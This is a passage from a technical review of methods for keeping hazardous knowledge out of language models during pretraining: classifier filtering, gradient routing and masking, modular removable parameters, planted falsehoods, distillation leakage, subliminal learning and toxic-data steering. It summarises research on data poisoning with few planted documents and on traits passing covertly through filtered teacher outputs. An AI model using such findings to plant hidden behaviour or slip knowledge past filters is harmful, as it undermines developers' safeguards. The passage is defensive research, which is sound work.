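One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags anything even slightly likely to be medical. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that larger models tolerated this better because they could learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything, which a developer already short of good text might not accept. Another approach is to confine the unwanted knowledge to parameters that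 the developer can delete, which depends less on every label being correct.

Imprecise labels can still be useful for training token classifiers. The researchers also trained classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, with every token inheriting the label of the text around it. These classifiers were only slightly worse at labelling tokens than those trained on token-level labels. Using them to filter training data also gave only slightly worse results in the models trained on that data, although the gap grew with model size.

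In another test, the researchers used a small, weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but did consistently worse than it on whole documents. This matters for subjects where no existing model can supply reliable labels.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities. In early experiments, 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web text did poorly even on medical tests, so the researchers had to use an educational corpus.

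Medicine is in some ways an easy target because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and Gemma already had hundreds of features for it. The researchers acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder trained on a small model might not have suitable features for a more difficult subject. They also based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they later used as tests. The definition covers symptoms, drugs and virology, for example, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. A developer worried about a real hazard would rarely have tests that matched the filter so well.

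Many hazards are also harder to separate from useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, which overlaps heavily with defending computer systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Medicine is a broad domain, so it probably shows filtering at its best.

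The filter also detects medical *knowledge*, whereas the aim is to remove text that teaches medical *capability*. A passage on statistics or chemistry might help a model reason about drugs without containing any medical tokens, and the classifier would not filter it out.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend towards stronger effects in larger models could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

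## When the filter misses documents: confining knowledge to removable parameters

Suppose that a corpus has 400 million documents and that 0.1 per cent of them, or 400,000, are about a subject the developer wants to remove. A filter that catches 98 per cent of these and removes 8.42 per cent of the whole corpus leaves 8,000 documents on the subject and discards about 33 million harmless ones. The example is invented, but the corpus size and the filter's two percentages are close to those for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

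Only 1.2 per cent of the discarded documents in this example are about the subject, whereas on its labelled test set the *Deep Ignorance* keyword filter had a precision of 44 per cent. Precision depends on how common the subject is. If π is the share of documents about the subject, r the share of those that the filter flags and f the share of harmless documents that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

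In the example, f is about 8.3 per cent. If r and f stayed the same, precision would be 44 per cent on a test set in which 6 per cent of the documents were relevant. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of relevant documents than a web crawl does, because otherwise researchers would have to label thousands of documents to find a few useful ones. The corpus would need to contain about 15 million documents on the subject for precision to be 44 per cent there too.

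### How much the leftover text matters

The 8,000 missed documents are about one in 46,000 of those that remain. The Hubble models memorised a passage less when it made up a smaller share of the corpus, which suggests that the missed documents would have little effect. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about the same small number of planted documents could change a model's behaviour whatever the size of the corpus.

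The two findings need not conflict. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on larger corpora, whereas Wei and colleagues compared two corpus sizes at the same model size. Larger models learn more from each copy of a text, which could offset the dilution. The experiments also differed in whether they measured memorised passages or planted behaviour. Later training gradually overwrites a memorised passage, but it may not overwrite a planted behaviour that ordinary text never involves.

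A body of knowledge differs from both because thousands of documents can each teach part of it. How much a model learns may not grow steadily with the amount of text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports thresholds in both model size and the share of knowledge-rich text in the mixture. If larger models have lower thresholds, as the Hubble results would suggest, a large model could learn a good deal from the text the filter misses even when a small one learns almost nothing from it. Even a few wrong labels considerably weakened token filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

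### Gradient routing

A developer who can't find every relevant document could confine what the model learns from the missed ones to parameters that can be deleted afterwards. Training a model so that chosen knowledge gathers in known parameters is called *localisation*. Memorisation sinks do this for repeated passages. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general technique, in which the developer chooses which parameters each piece of text may update. The model makes its predictions as usual, but a mask blocks or weakens the gradient to the other parameters.

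The researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added neurons to some of the layers, steered updates from the labelled forest stories into those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of training on other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

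When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so as more text was routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to *absorption*. Labelled forest stories first create features for forests in the added neurons. These neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so they leave less error for the rest of the network to correct, as memorisation sinks do. For example, if they raise the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.9, the error on that word's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The rest of the network therefore learns less about forests from the unlabelled story.

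Results from an older design called DEMix support the absorption explanation. DEMix has one network for forest stories and another for everything else, and only one is active at a time. The forest network can't help predict unlabelled forest stories, so the other network has to learn them in full. DEMix failed whenever some labels were missing.

Absorption can also extend beyond the labelled text. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became aligned with that dimension too. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and 1.69 on biology papers. They then briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage and retrained it on two biology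 papers, which is a very light test of relearning. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking and tested how well it works when some labels are wrong. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP neurons as removable parameters, and the rest of the model was permanent. The table shows how they treated each kind of text.

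| Training text | Parameters active | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Permanent only | Permanent only |

After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero. Unlabelled text can update every parameter, so the method relies on absorption to draw any unwanted knowledge from that text towards the removable ones. Text with a confident label trains the permanent parameters to work without the removable ones. This guards against the co-adaptation that spoiled Ghosal and colleagues' first attempt to isolate memorised stories.

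The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at a layer's activations. This also changed the gradients that reached earlier layers, and it still let unwanted text update the weights that carry a layer's results back to the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues instead compute every gradient normally, then set those of the permanent parameters to zero. In their tests, this damaged the model less and removed more of the unwanted subject.

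### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the capability to remove. They withheld the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories. Filtering left these stories in the training data as if they were English, while masking treated them as unlabelled text.

Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at every error rate above zero. With 1 per cent of the Spanish stories missed, the masked model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as after perfect filtering. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80 per cent of training.

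To measure how much Spanish reached the permanent parameters, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the masked model, and defined

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training}}$$

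When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the labels missing, and it fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition.

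At a leakage of 1 per cent, the 8,000 missed documents in the opening example would teach a model about as much as 80 documents normally would. The result would probably be worse on a real corpus. The unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones, whereas a real filter tends to miss documents that differ from those it catches. Spanish is also unusually easy to tell from English.

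The leakage figures may be too low even for Spanish. Setting parameters to zero can make a model give some words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss without removing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage measurements.

They also looked for direct evidence of absorption by measuring the updates that each language would cause with no masking. Relative to parameter size, Spanish stories mainly changed the removable parameters and English stories mainly changed the permanent ones. But the permanent parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. They had trained this model with perfect labels, so the measurement shows that Spanish mainly updates neurons already specialised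 in it, but not how well that specialisation develops when many labels are missing.

### Biology in Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article to one category. This made labelling errors unavoidable, since an article classified as medicine may explain a lot of biology.

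They compared masking against two filters. The weak one removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the *compute penalty* for each method. A penalty of 95 per cent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5 per cent of the compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

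| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Compared with the weak filter, though, it removed only a little more biology and did much more damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking has the better trade-off because its biology loss was higher at any given loss on the other subjects. That comparison uses checkpoints from throughout training, but a developer with a fixed compute budget may care more about the final models in the table.

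The paper gives the penalty on general subjects as 5 per cent in some places and 6 in others. The penalty relative to filtering is larger, because the filtered models used the steps they saved to train on other articles. From the table's figures, the masked model's general performance corresponded to about 14 per cent less compute than the weakly filtered model's. These conversions are rough. Biology made up only 3.7 per cent of the tokens, so it is surprising that replacing it with other articles would help as much as 10 per cent more compute.

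### Relearning biology

In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the masked model each needed 92 million.

The masked model had trained on all the biology articles, roughly 140 million tokens, yet it relearned no faster than a model that had trained on none of them, so little usable biology can have remained in its permanent parameters. But its higher biology loss before fine-tuning didn't make it any more resistant to relearning than the strictly filtered model. The filtered and masked models finished within 25 steps of one another, out of about 350, which is too close to rank them from this test.

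A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general performance roughly matched the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

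Once most of the biology is gone, relearning time seems to depend mainly on how quickly the model can learn the subject from scratch. Removing three more categories of articles added only 7 million tokens to the relearning time. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that the speed of learning from scratch can vary even after complete filtering.

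The method in *DETER* takes one step of gradient ascent on removed medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, which slows later learning of medical text much more than filtering alone. At one billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The ratio between these token counts grew from 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. The largest model trained with this method did somewhat worse on biology questions than the one trained with filtering alone.

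So resistance can exceed the level at which masking and strict filtering tied in the Wikipedia test. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of what the *DETER* model trained on, and a determined person could easily collect that much text.

### Larger models and several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of localisation during pretraining. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each subject its own small block of neurons in every layer. The test covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject's neurons can be kept or removed separately, so a developer could offer 16 combinations of subjects from a single training run.

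Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, switching off a module removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering did. The models with a module switched off also resisted relearning the subject about as well as filtered models, but that test used only half a million tokens per subject. The researchers expect that with much more text, even filtered models would partly recover the knowledge.

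With half the labels missing, a 400-million-parameter GRAM model had the same loss on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training. The filtered model had the same loss as the ordinary model after 85 per cent. This result supports the main finding from the Spanish experiment, and it comes from more realistic text. The runs with larger models all used complete labels, so nobody knows whether leakage keeps falling beyond the 64 million parameters that Shilov and colleagues tested. Roland and colleagues also attribute the advantage over filtering to absorption, but regard that explanation as unconfirmed.

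A company that wants to offer the full model to trusted users also needs it to be good at the sensitive subject before removal. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model was not good at biology, where it had an 85 per cent compute penalty even before they set any parameters to zero. One reason is that 64 neurons and one attention head per layer had to learn nearly all of the biology.

GRAM eases this problem by letting some of the labelled text update the shared parameters as well. On children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised the share of labelled text that did this from none to all. Performance on the subjects they kept rose from that of an ordinary model 88 per cent of the way through training to slightly better than that of a fully trained one. But performance on the removed subjects also rose, from the 69 per cent point to the 89 per cent point, so the change that helped trusted users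 also weakened removal for everyone else.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

All of these methods require the developer to plan for removal before pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge into removable parameters in models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token.

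REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that biology text activates more than general text does. During further training, biology text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and can't activate the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent, and RMU lowered it further to 32.4. Much of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the old parameters, where RMU could only suppress it. Together, the two steps lowered the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent.

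Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding life-science material. When they put the new experts back for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, the WMDP-Bio score rose only to 42.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for a model unlearned with RMU alone. Only someone who still has those experts can do this. When they fine-tuned the model without the experts, as a customer would have to, the score rose to 63.0 per cent, almost exactly its level before RMU.

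## Synthetic text: paraphrases, planted falsehoods and teacher outputs

Filtering and gradient routing both depend on labels of each document's subject. *Synthetic data*, training text that a model wrote or rewrote, makes these labels less reliable because it can teach a model things that its stated subject doesn't reveal. Developers add such text on purpose. In Olmo 3, for example, machine-written questions and answers based on Wikipedia made up 3 per cent of the midtraining tokens and about 0.05 per cent of all tokens before post-training. Any other synthetic sources would raise the total share of synthetic data.

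How much of a corpus is synthetic probably matters less than what the synthetic text contains. Paraphrased true biographies and false virology papers could make up the same share of a corpus and have opposite effects on what a model knows. The experiments on Hubble, Deep Ignorance and distillation compare kinds of synthetic text, or training with and without it. None of them increases the share in steps and then measures removal, so they can't show whether more synthetic text makes removal easier or harder overall.

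### Rewording instead of repeating

In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, the frequently mentioned people had both more biographies and more wordings than the others, so either could have made the facts about them harder to unlearn. Wei and colleagues trained two more Hubble models that help separate these two possible causes. The models have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens with the same insertions as before, except that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the invented biographies and the MMLU questions. A biography assigned 64 copies now appeared in 64 wordings. A program rejected any rewording that dropped one of the person's details.

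The effect of rewording on recall depended on the prompt. When testers gave 8B models a biography with one detail missing and asked them to choose that detail from a list, the model trained on exact copies scored 100 per cent and the model trained on rewordings scored 89 per cent. When testers gave only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings chose correctly more often at high copy counts.

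With exact copies, the same words always come before a person's university, so a model can learn the university as the next part of a fixed text. That helps only if the prompt repeats the text. Varied wordings make the preceding words a less reliable cue and the person's name a more useful one. Wei and colleagues found that, when prompted with little more than a name, models trained on exact copies usually did worse on details from later in the biography. The result agrees with earlier controlled work on smaller models by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that varied restatement made facts easier to retrieve with new questions.

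Rewording did not help in every case. The 1B model trained on rewordings could sometimes pick a personal detail from a list but could not produce one without the list. Both models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions after training on reworded versions that included the answers. The test itself may be part of the reason, since the standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28 per cent, where guessing scores 25.

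### Whether reworded facts are harder to remove

Better recall of a fact from a person's name alone isn't evidence that the fact is harder to remove. Removal could be harder because a forget set written in one style may leave other ways of retrieving the fact intact. But if all the wordings strengthen a single association between the person and the detail, weakening that association could affect recall under every wording.

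*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* favours the second possibility. It found that unlearning worked better on facts that models had learned from paraphrased descriptions. If this also holds in pretraining, varied wording does not explain why Krishnan's frequent facts were harder to unlearn, and the number of mentions is the likelier cause. However, those models learned the facts in fine-tuning. The scores also measure the balance between forgetting and retention, which can improve even if no knowledge is removed from the parameters.

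The Hubble models would allow a direct test. The training data for the two 8B models trained on 100 billion tokens included biographies of the same invented people equally often, as exact copies for one model and as paraphrases for the other. An experimenter could apply unlearning to some of the biographies in both models, fine-tune each model on part of the unlearned set and test it on the rest. Wei and colleagues' own unlearning experiments used only exact copies.

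Rewording makes removal harder when it relies on memorisation sinks. If a hash of the exact text determines each document's sinks, 64 rewordings of one biography will activate 64 different sets of sinks, and no single set will collect the person's details.

### False biology documents

If filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, training it on false statements about that subject might make the truth harder to teach later. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the WMDP-Bio forget set, the same papers they used for relearning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways. The weak version was supposed to contain changes a non-expert wouldn't notice. The strong version altered the text radically and added many references to high-school cell biology. The team then mixed these documents into the midtraining data.

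The false documents made the models slightly slower to relearn the biology, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they worked no better than filtering alone, and they often raised the models' biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two reasons. The false papers still exposed the models to biological concepts, which may have helped them exploit superficial cues in the test questions. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the models had no consistent false account to learn. For example, two papers might place the same protein in different wrong organs.

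The rewritten papers may also have kept some true biology, because a subtle rewrite has to leave many sentences unchanged. The filter had removed most other text of this kind from the corpus. Counting how many of the false documents still contained the correct answer to a test question would show whether true biology remained.

The team had expected better results because of an earlier, smaller success by Anthropic's alignment researchers, who had fine-tuned models on false information about hazardous subjects. The models almost always repeated this information, even in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The training documents were varied but all supported the same false claim, which fits the explanation that the *Deep Ignorance* documents were too inconsistent.

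The experiments also set different tasks. Anthropic's models already knew the true answers and had to give false ones instead, whereas the filtered models had never learned most of the material. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning on synthetic documents designed to implant beliefs often, but not always, produces what they count as genuine belief.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach on a propensity, using two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project. They trained the models on responses that complied with harmful requests, but incompetently. This training did not protect the models against jailbreaks, but circuit breaking did.

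### What a planted falsehood leaves behind

A model that reliably repeats a falsehood may still have the truth in its parameters. Deeb and Roger trained models on wrong answers, and their relearning test then recovered most of the true ones.

A planted answer can also give information away by itself. Suppose that a question has n equally likely answers, that training has erased every trace of the true one, and that the developer has planted one of the wrong answers at random. Anyone who knows that the planted answer is false can rule it out, and so gains

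$$\log_2 n - \log_2(n-1) = \log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$$

bits of information about the truth. With ten possible answers this is 0.15 bits out of 3.3, which hardly matters. With two it is the whole answer. If the World Health Organization could only have been founded in 1948 or 1949, a model that always gives the wrong year also reveals the right one. To satisfy Deeb and Roger's definition of removal exactly, the developer would have to draw the planted answer from all the possibilities, including the true one.

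### Leakage through a teacher's predictions

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's predictions as well as on text. Lee and colleagues use it in Unlearn-and-Distill to copy the behaviour of a teacher that has undergone unlearning, without copying the unwanted knowledge hidden in the teacher. But if the teacher's predictions still reflect that knowledge, filtering the text may not keep it from the student.

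Ordinary training raises the probability of the one token that comes next in the text. Distillation moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities for every token, including tokens that appear nowhere in the text. With p(v) for the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) for the student's, gradient descent pushes the student's raw score for v in proportion to

$$p(v) - q(v)$$

In ordinary training, 1 replaces p(v) for the token that actually comes next, and 0 replaces it for all others.

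In an online discussion of their paper, Lee and colleagues give the example of a company with two data centres, one of which the student shouldn't learn about. A filter removes every sentence that gives the secret location but keeps a harmless sentence about the other site. When the teacher is given that sentence up to the place name, it assigns both locations a high probability. Suppose the teacher assigns the secret location 0.4 and the student assigns it 0.001. Distillation then pushes the student's score for the secret location up by 0.399, while ordinary training on the same sentence would push it down very slightly.

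Lee and colleagues saw such leakage in a preliminary experiment with children's stories. They filtered the unwanted stories out of the distillation text, but the student still performed well on them. The wanted and unwanted stories probably provided very similar contexts, so the teacher's predictions on the wanted stories contained a lot of information about the unwanted ones. The same procedure worked when the text to keep was English and the text to remove was Korean. A Korean word is rarely a likely continuation of an English sentence, so the teacher's predictions contained little information about Korean. The paper gives no figures for either experiment, but the contrast is what we would expect from this mechanism.

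Most hazardous subjects are closer to the children's stories. General biology text often reaches a point where the next words could be about dual-use biology, and a teacher that knows the subject could reveal some of it in its token probabilities. A document filter can't detect this because the text itself is harmless. Checking only the teacher's most likely token isn't enough, since the student also learns from the second and third most likely.

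Unlearning the teacher first should reduce the leak, but the size of the reduction may depend on the unlearning method. One commenter argued that RMU roughly makes a model produce noise on text it recognises as harmful and leaves its other predictions alone, in which case an RMU teacher would leak about as much on harmless text as the original model. One of the researchers replied that small differences in the predictions on harmless text probably matter, but the team had not tested this. The arithmetic results are consistent with the commenter's concern, since the student distilled from the RMU teacher was much easier to retrain than the oracle. However, the RMU teacher also still answered some multiplication and division problems correctly, which could instead explain why its student was easier to retrain.

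### Subliminal learning

A student model that trains only on text sampled from a teacher model gets less information than one that sees all the teacher's probabilities, and a developer can filter that text for the unwanted subject. Some of the teacher's traits still pass to the student, an effect called *subliminal learning* that Cloud, Le and others reported in 2025. They prompted a teacher to love a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any output that contained words. Students fine-tuned on the remaining numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

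Their theory assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's. They found no such transfer between models that started from different parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that the effect occurs mainly when the two models share a starting point.

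More recent experiments show that the effect is stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but that this isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small Pythia and OLMo models whose training histories they could compare. The table gives the share of runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability in those runs.

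| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out runs that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even weaker. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

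Filtering individual documents may not remove the signal, because some of it lies in the statistics of the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. Pythia students trained on these sequences still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, while OLMo students showed only 5 to 36 per cent. The order of the numbers therefore matters more in some models than in others.

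A shared starting point mattered much less when the student continued passages of ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between models with different starting parameters, data orders and corpora, and pairs based on the same model had no consistent advantage. In a test with larger models and other model families, it passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

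Much of this transfer seems to come from the same leak as in the data-centre example. Tang and colleagues had screened the text for the animal, but the teacher still gave animal words some probability. When they limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, the transfer fell sharply. It almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes. A developer could exclude tokens in the same way for an unwanted subject with a distinctive vocabulary, but could hardly do so for a subject that people discuss in ordinary words.

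Pythia students taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 in pretraining acquired almost none of the preference from fully trained teachers, but students taken from step 4,000 onwards did acquire it. A randomly initialised student might therefore be protected from acquiring such a preference at the start of distillation but become susceptible early in a long run.

It isn't clear how often subliminal learning would occur in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it occurred in a Qwen chat model when they trained with LoRA, but not when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. At one LoRA setting, the student named wolves in 50 per cent of answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had no instructions, compared with 9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues found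 transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller Pythia model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary, but the dependence on the prompt still suggests that the effect is fragile.

Tang and colleagues tested only simple preferences, for animals, trees and colours. A preference for bears can pass to a student as a general shift towards one word, but knowledge of virology consists of many separate facts, and the student would have to learn each one. Developers who distil from a teacher with unwanted knowledge therefore have stronger evidence for concern about the teacher's direct predictions on the subject than about hidden signals in unrelated text.

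## Toxic text: why more of it can make toxicity easier to suppress

Developers have long filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, and some still do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing not-safe-for-work text. But writing insults is a propensity rather than a capability, so the evidence that filtering works for biology and medicine may not apply to it. In several experiments, it was easier to stop models from producing toxic text when they had been trained on more of it.

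### Recognising toxic text and writing it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the C4 web corpus. They scored each document with Perspective API, an automatic classifier for insults, threats and profanity, and removed those that scored above various thresholds. The heaviest filter kept 61 per cent of the corpus.

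Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, even after the researchers had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples. A model trained with an *inverse* filter, which removed the 8 per cent of text with the lowest toxicity scores, was the best at recognising toxic text.

Filtering also affected how well models answered questions unrelated to toxicity. Average performance fell by 2.7 per cent with the heaviest filter and rose by 1.7 per cent with the inverse filter. Having less training data may explain the fall but not the rise, because the inverse filter removed data too.

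### Rare features overlap more with others

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that recognises toxicity better is also easier to control. Their explanation starts from the idea that a network represents each feature of a text, such as its language or tone, as a direction in its activations. A network usually has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If v<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between it and any other feature's direction:

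$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means a developer can change the feature without affecting any other. At 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units along one direction also moves them 8 units along another. This definition is narrower than the shared use of parameters that makes memorised stories hard to remove, but in both cases changing one thing can also change others.

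For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound limits how well the directions can avoid one another:

$$\max_i E_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues built a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Real directions can't reach it in this case, and the best arrangement has a largest cosine of 0.5. The bound applies to the most entangled feature, so a single feature can fall below it if the others are closer together.

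The toy model was a four-layer transformer trained on symbols from three random sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, and the researchers counted each sequence as a feature. They made one source rarer than the others and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features from the common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Those from the rare source were more entangled, but the difference shrank as the rare source's share of the data grew.

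By analogy, a model trained on carefully cleaned text might represent toxicity along a direction that it mostly uses for another feature. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then damage that feature too.

### Models trained on posts from 4chan

To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 and kept the amount of clean text fixed, so that a loss of clean text could not explain any harm from the added posts. They trained two models on each mixture.

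Adding 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, the MMLU score was 31.2 per cent without 4chan, 32.8 per cent with a 20 per cent share and 31.4 per cent with a 25 per cent share. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51 or 52 per cent.

The researchers then used *probes*, simple linear classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. They trained one on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the model without it. The model with 4chan data also had more heads with high probe accuracy, which matters because the steering method uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

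That method, *inference-time intervention*, shifts the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from the toxic direction while the model generates text, without changing its parameters. The researchers compared three steering strengths against a prompt asking for respectful output, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes on pairs of better and worse answers.

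The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan data. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss is on ordinary web text, so a rise means that general performance got worse.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
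|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

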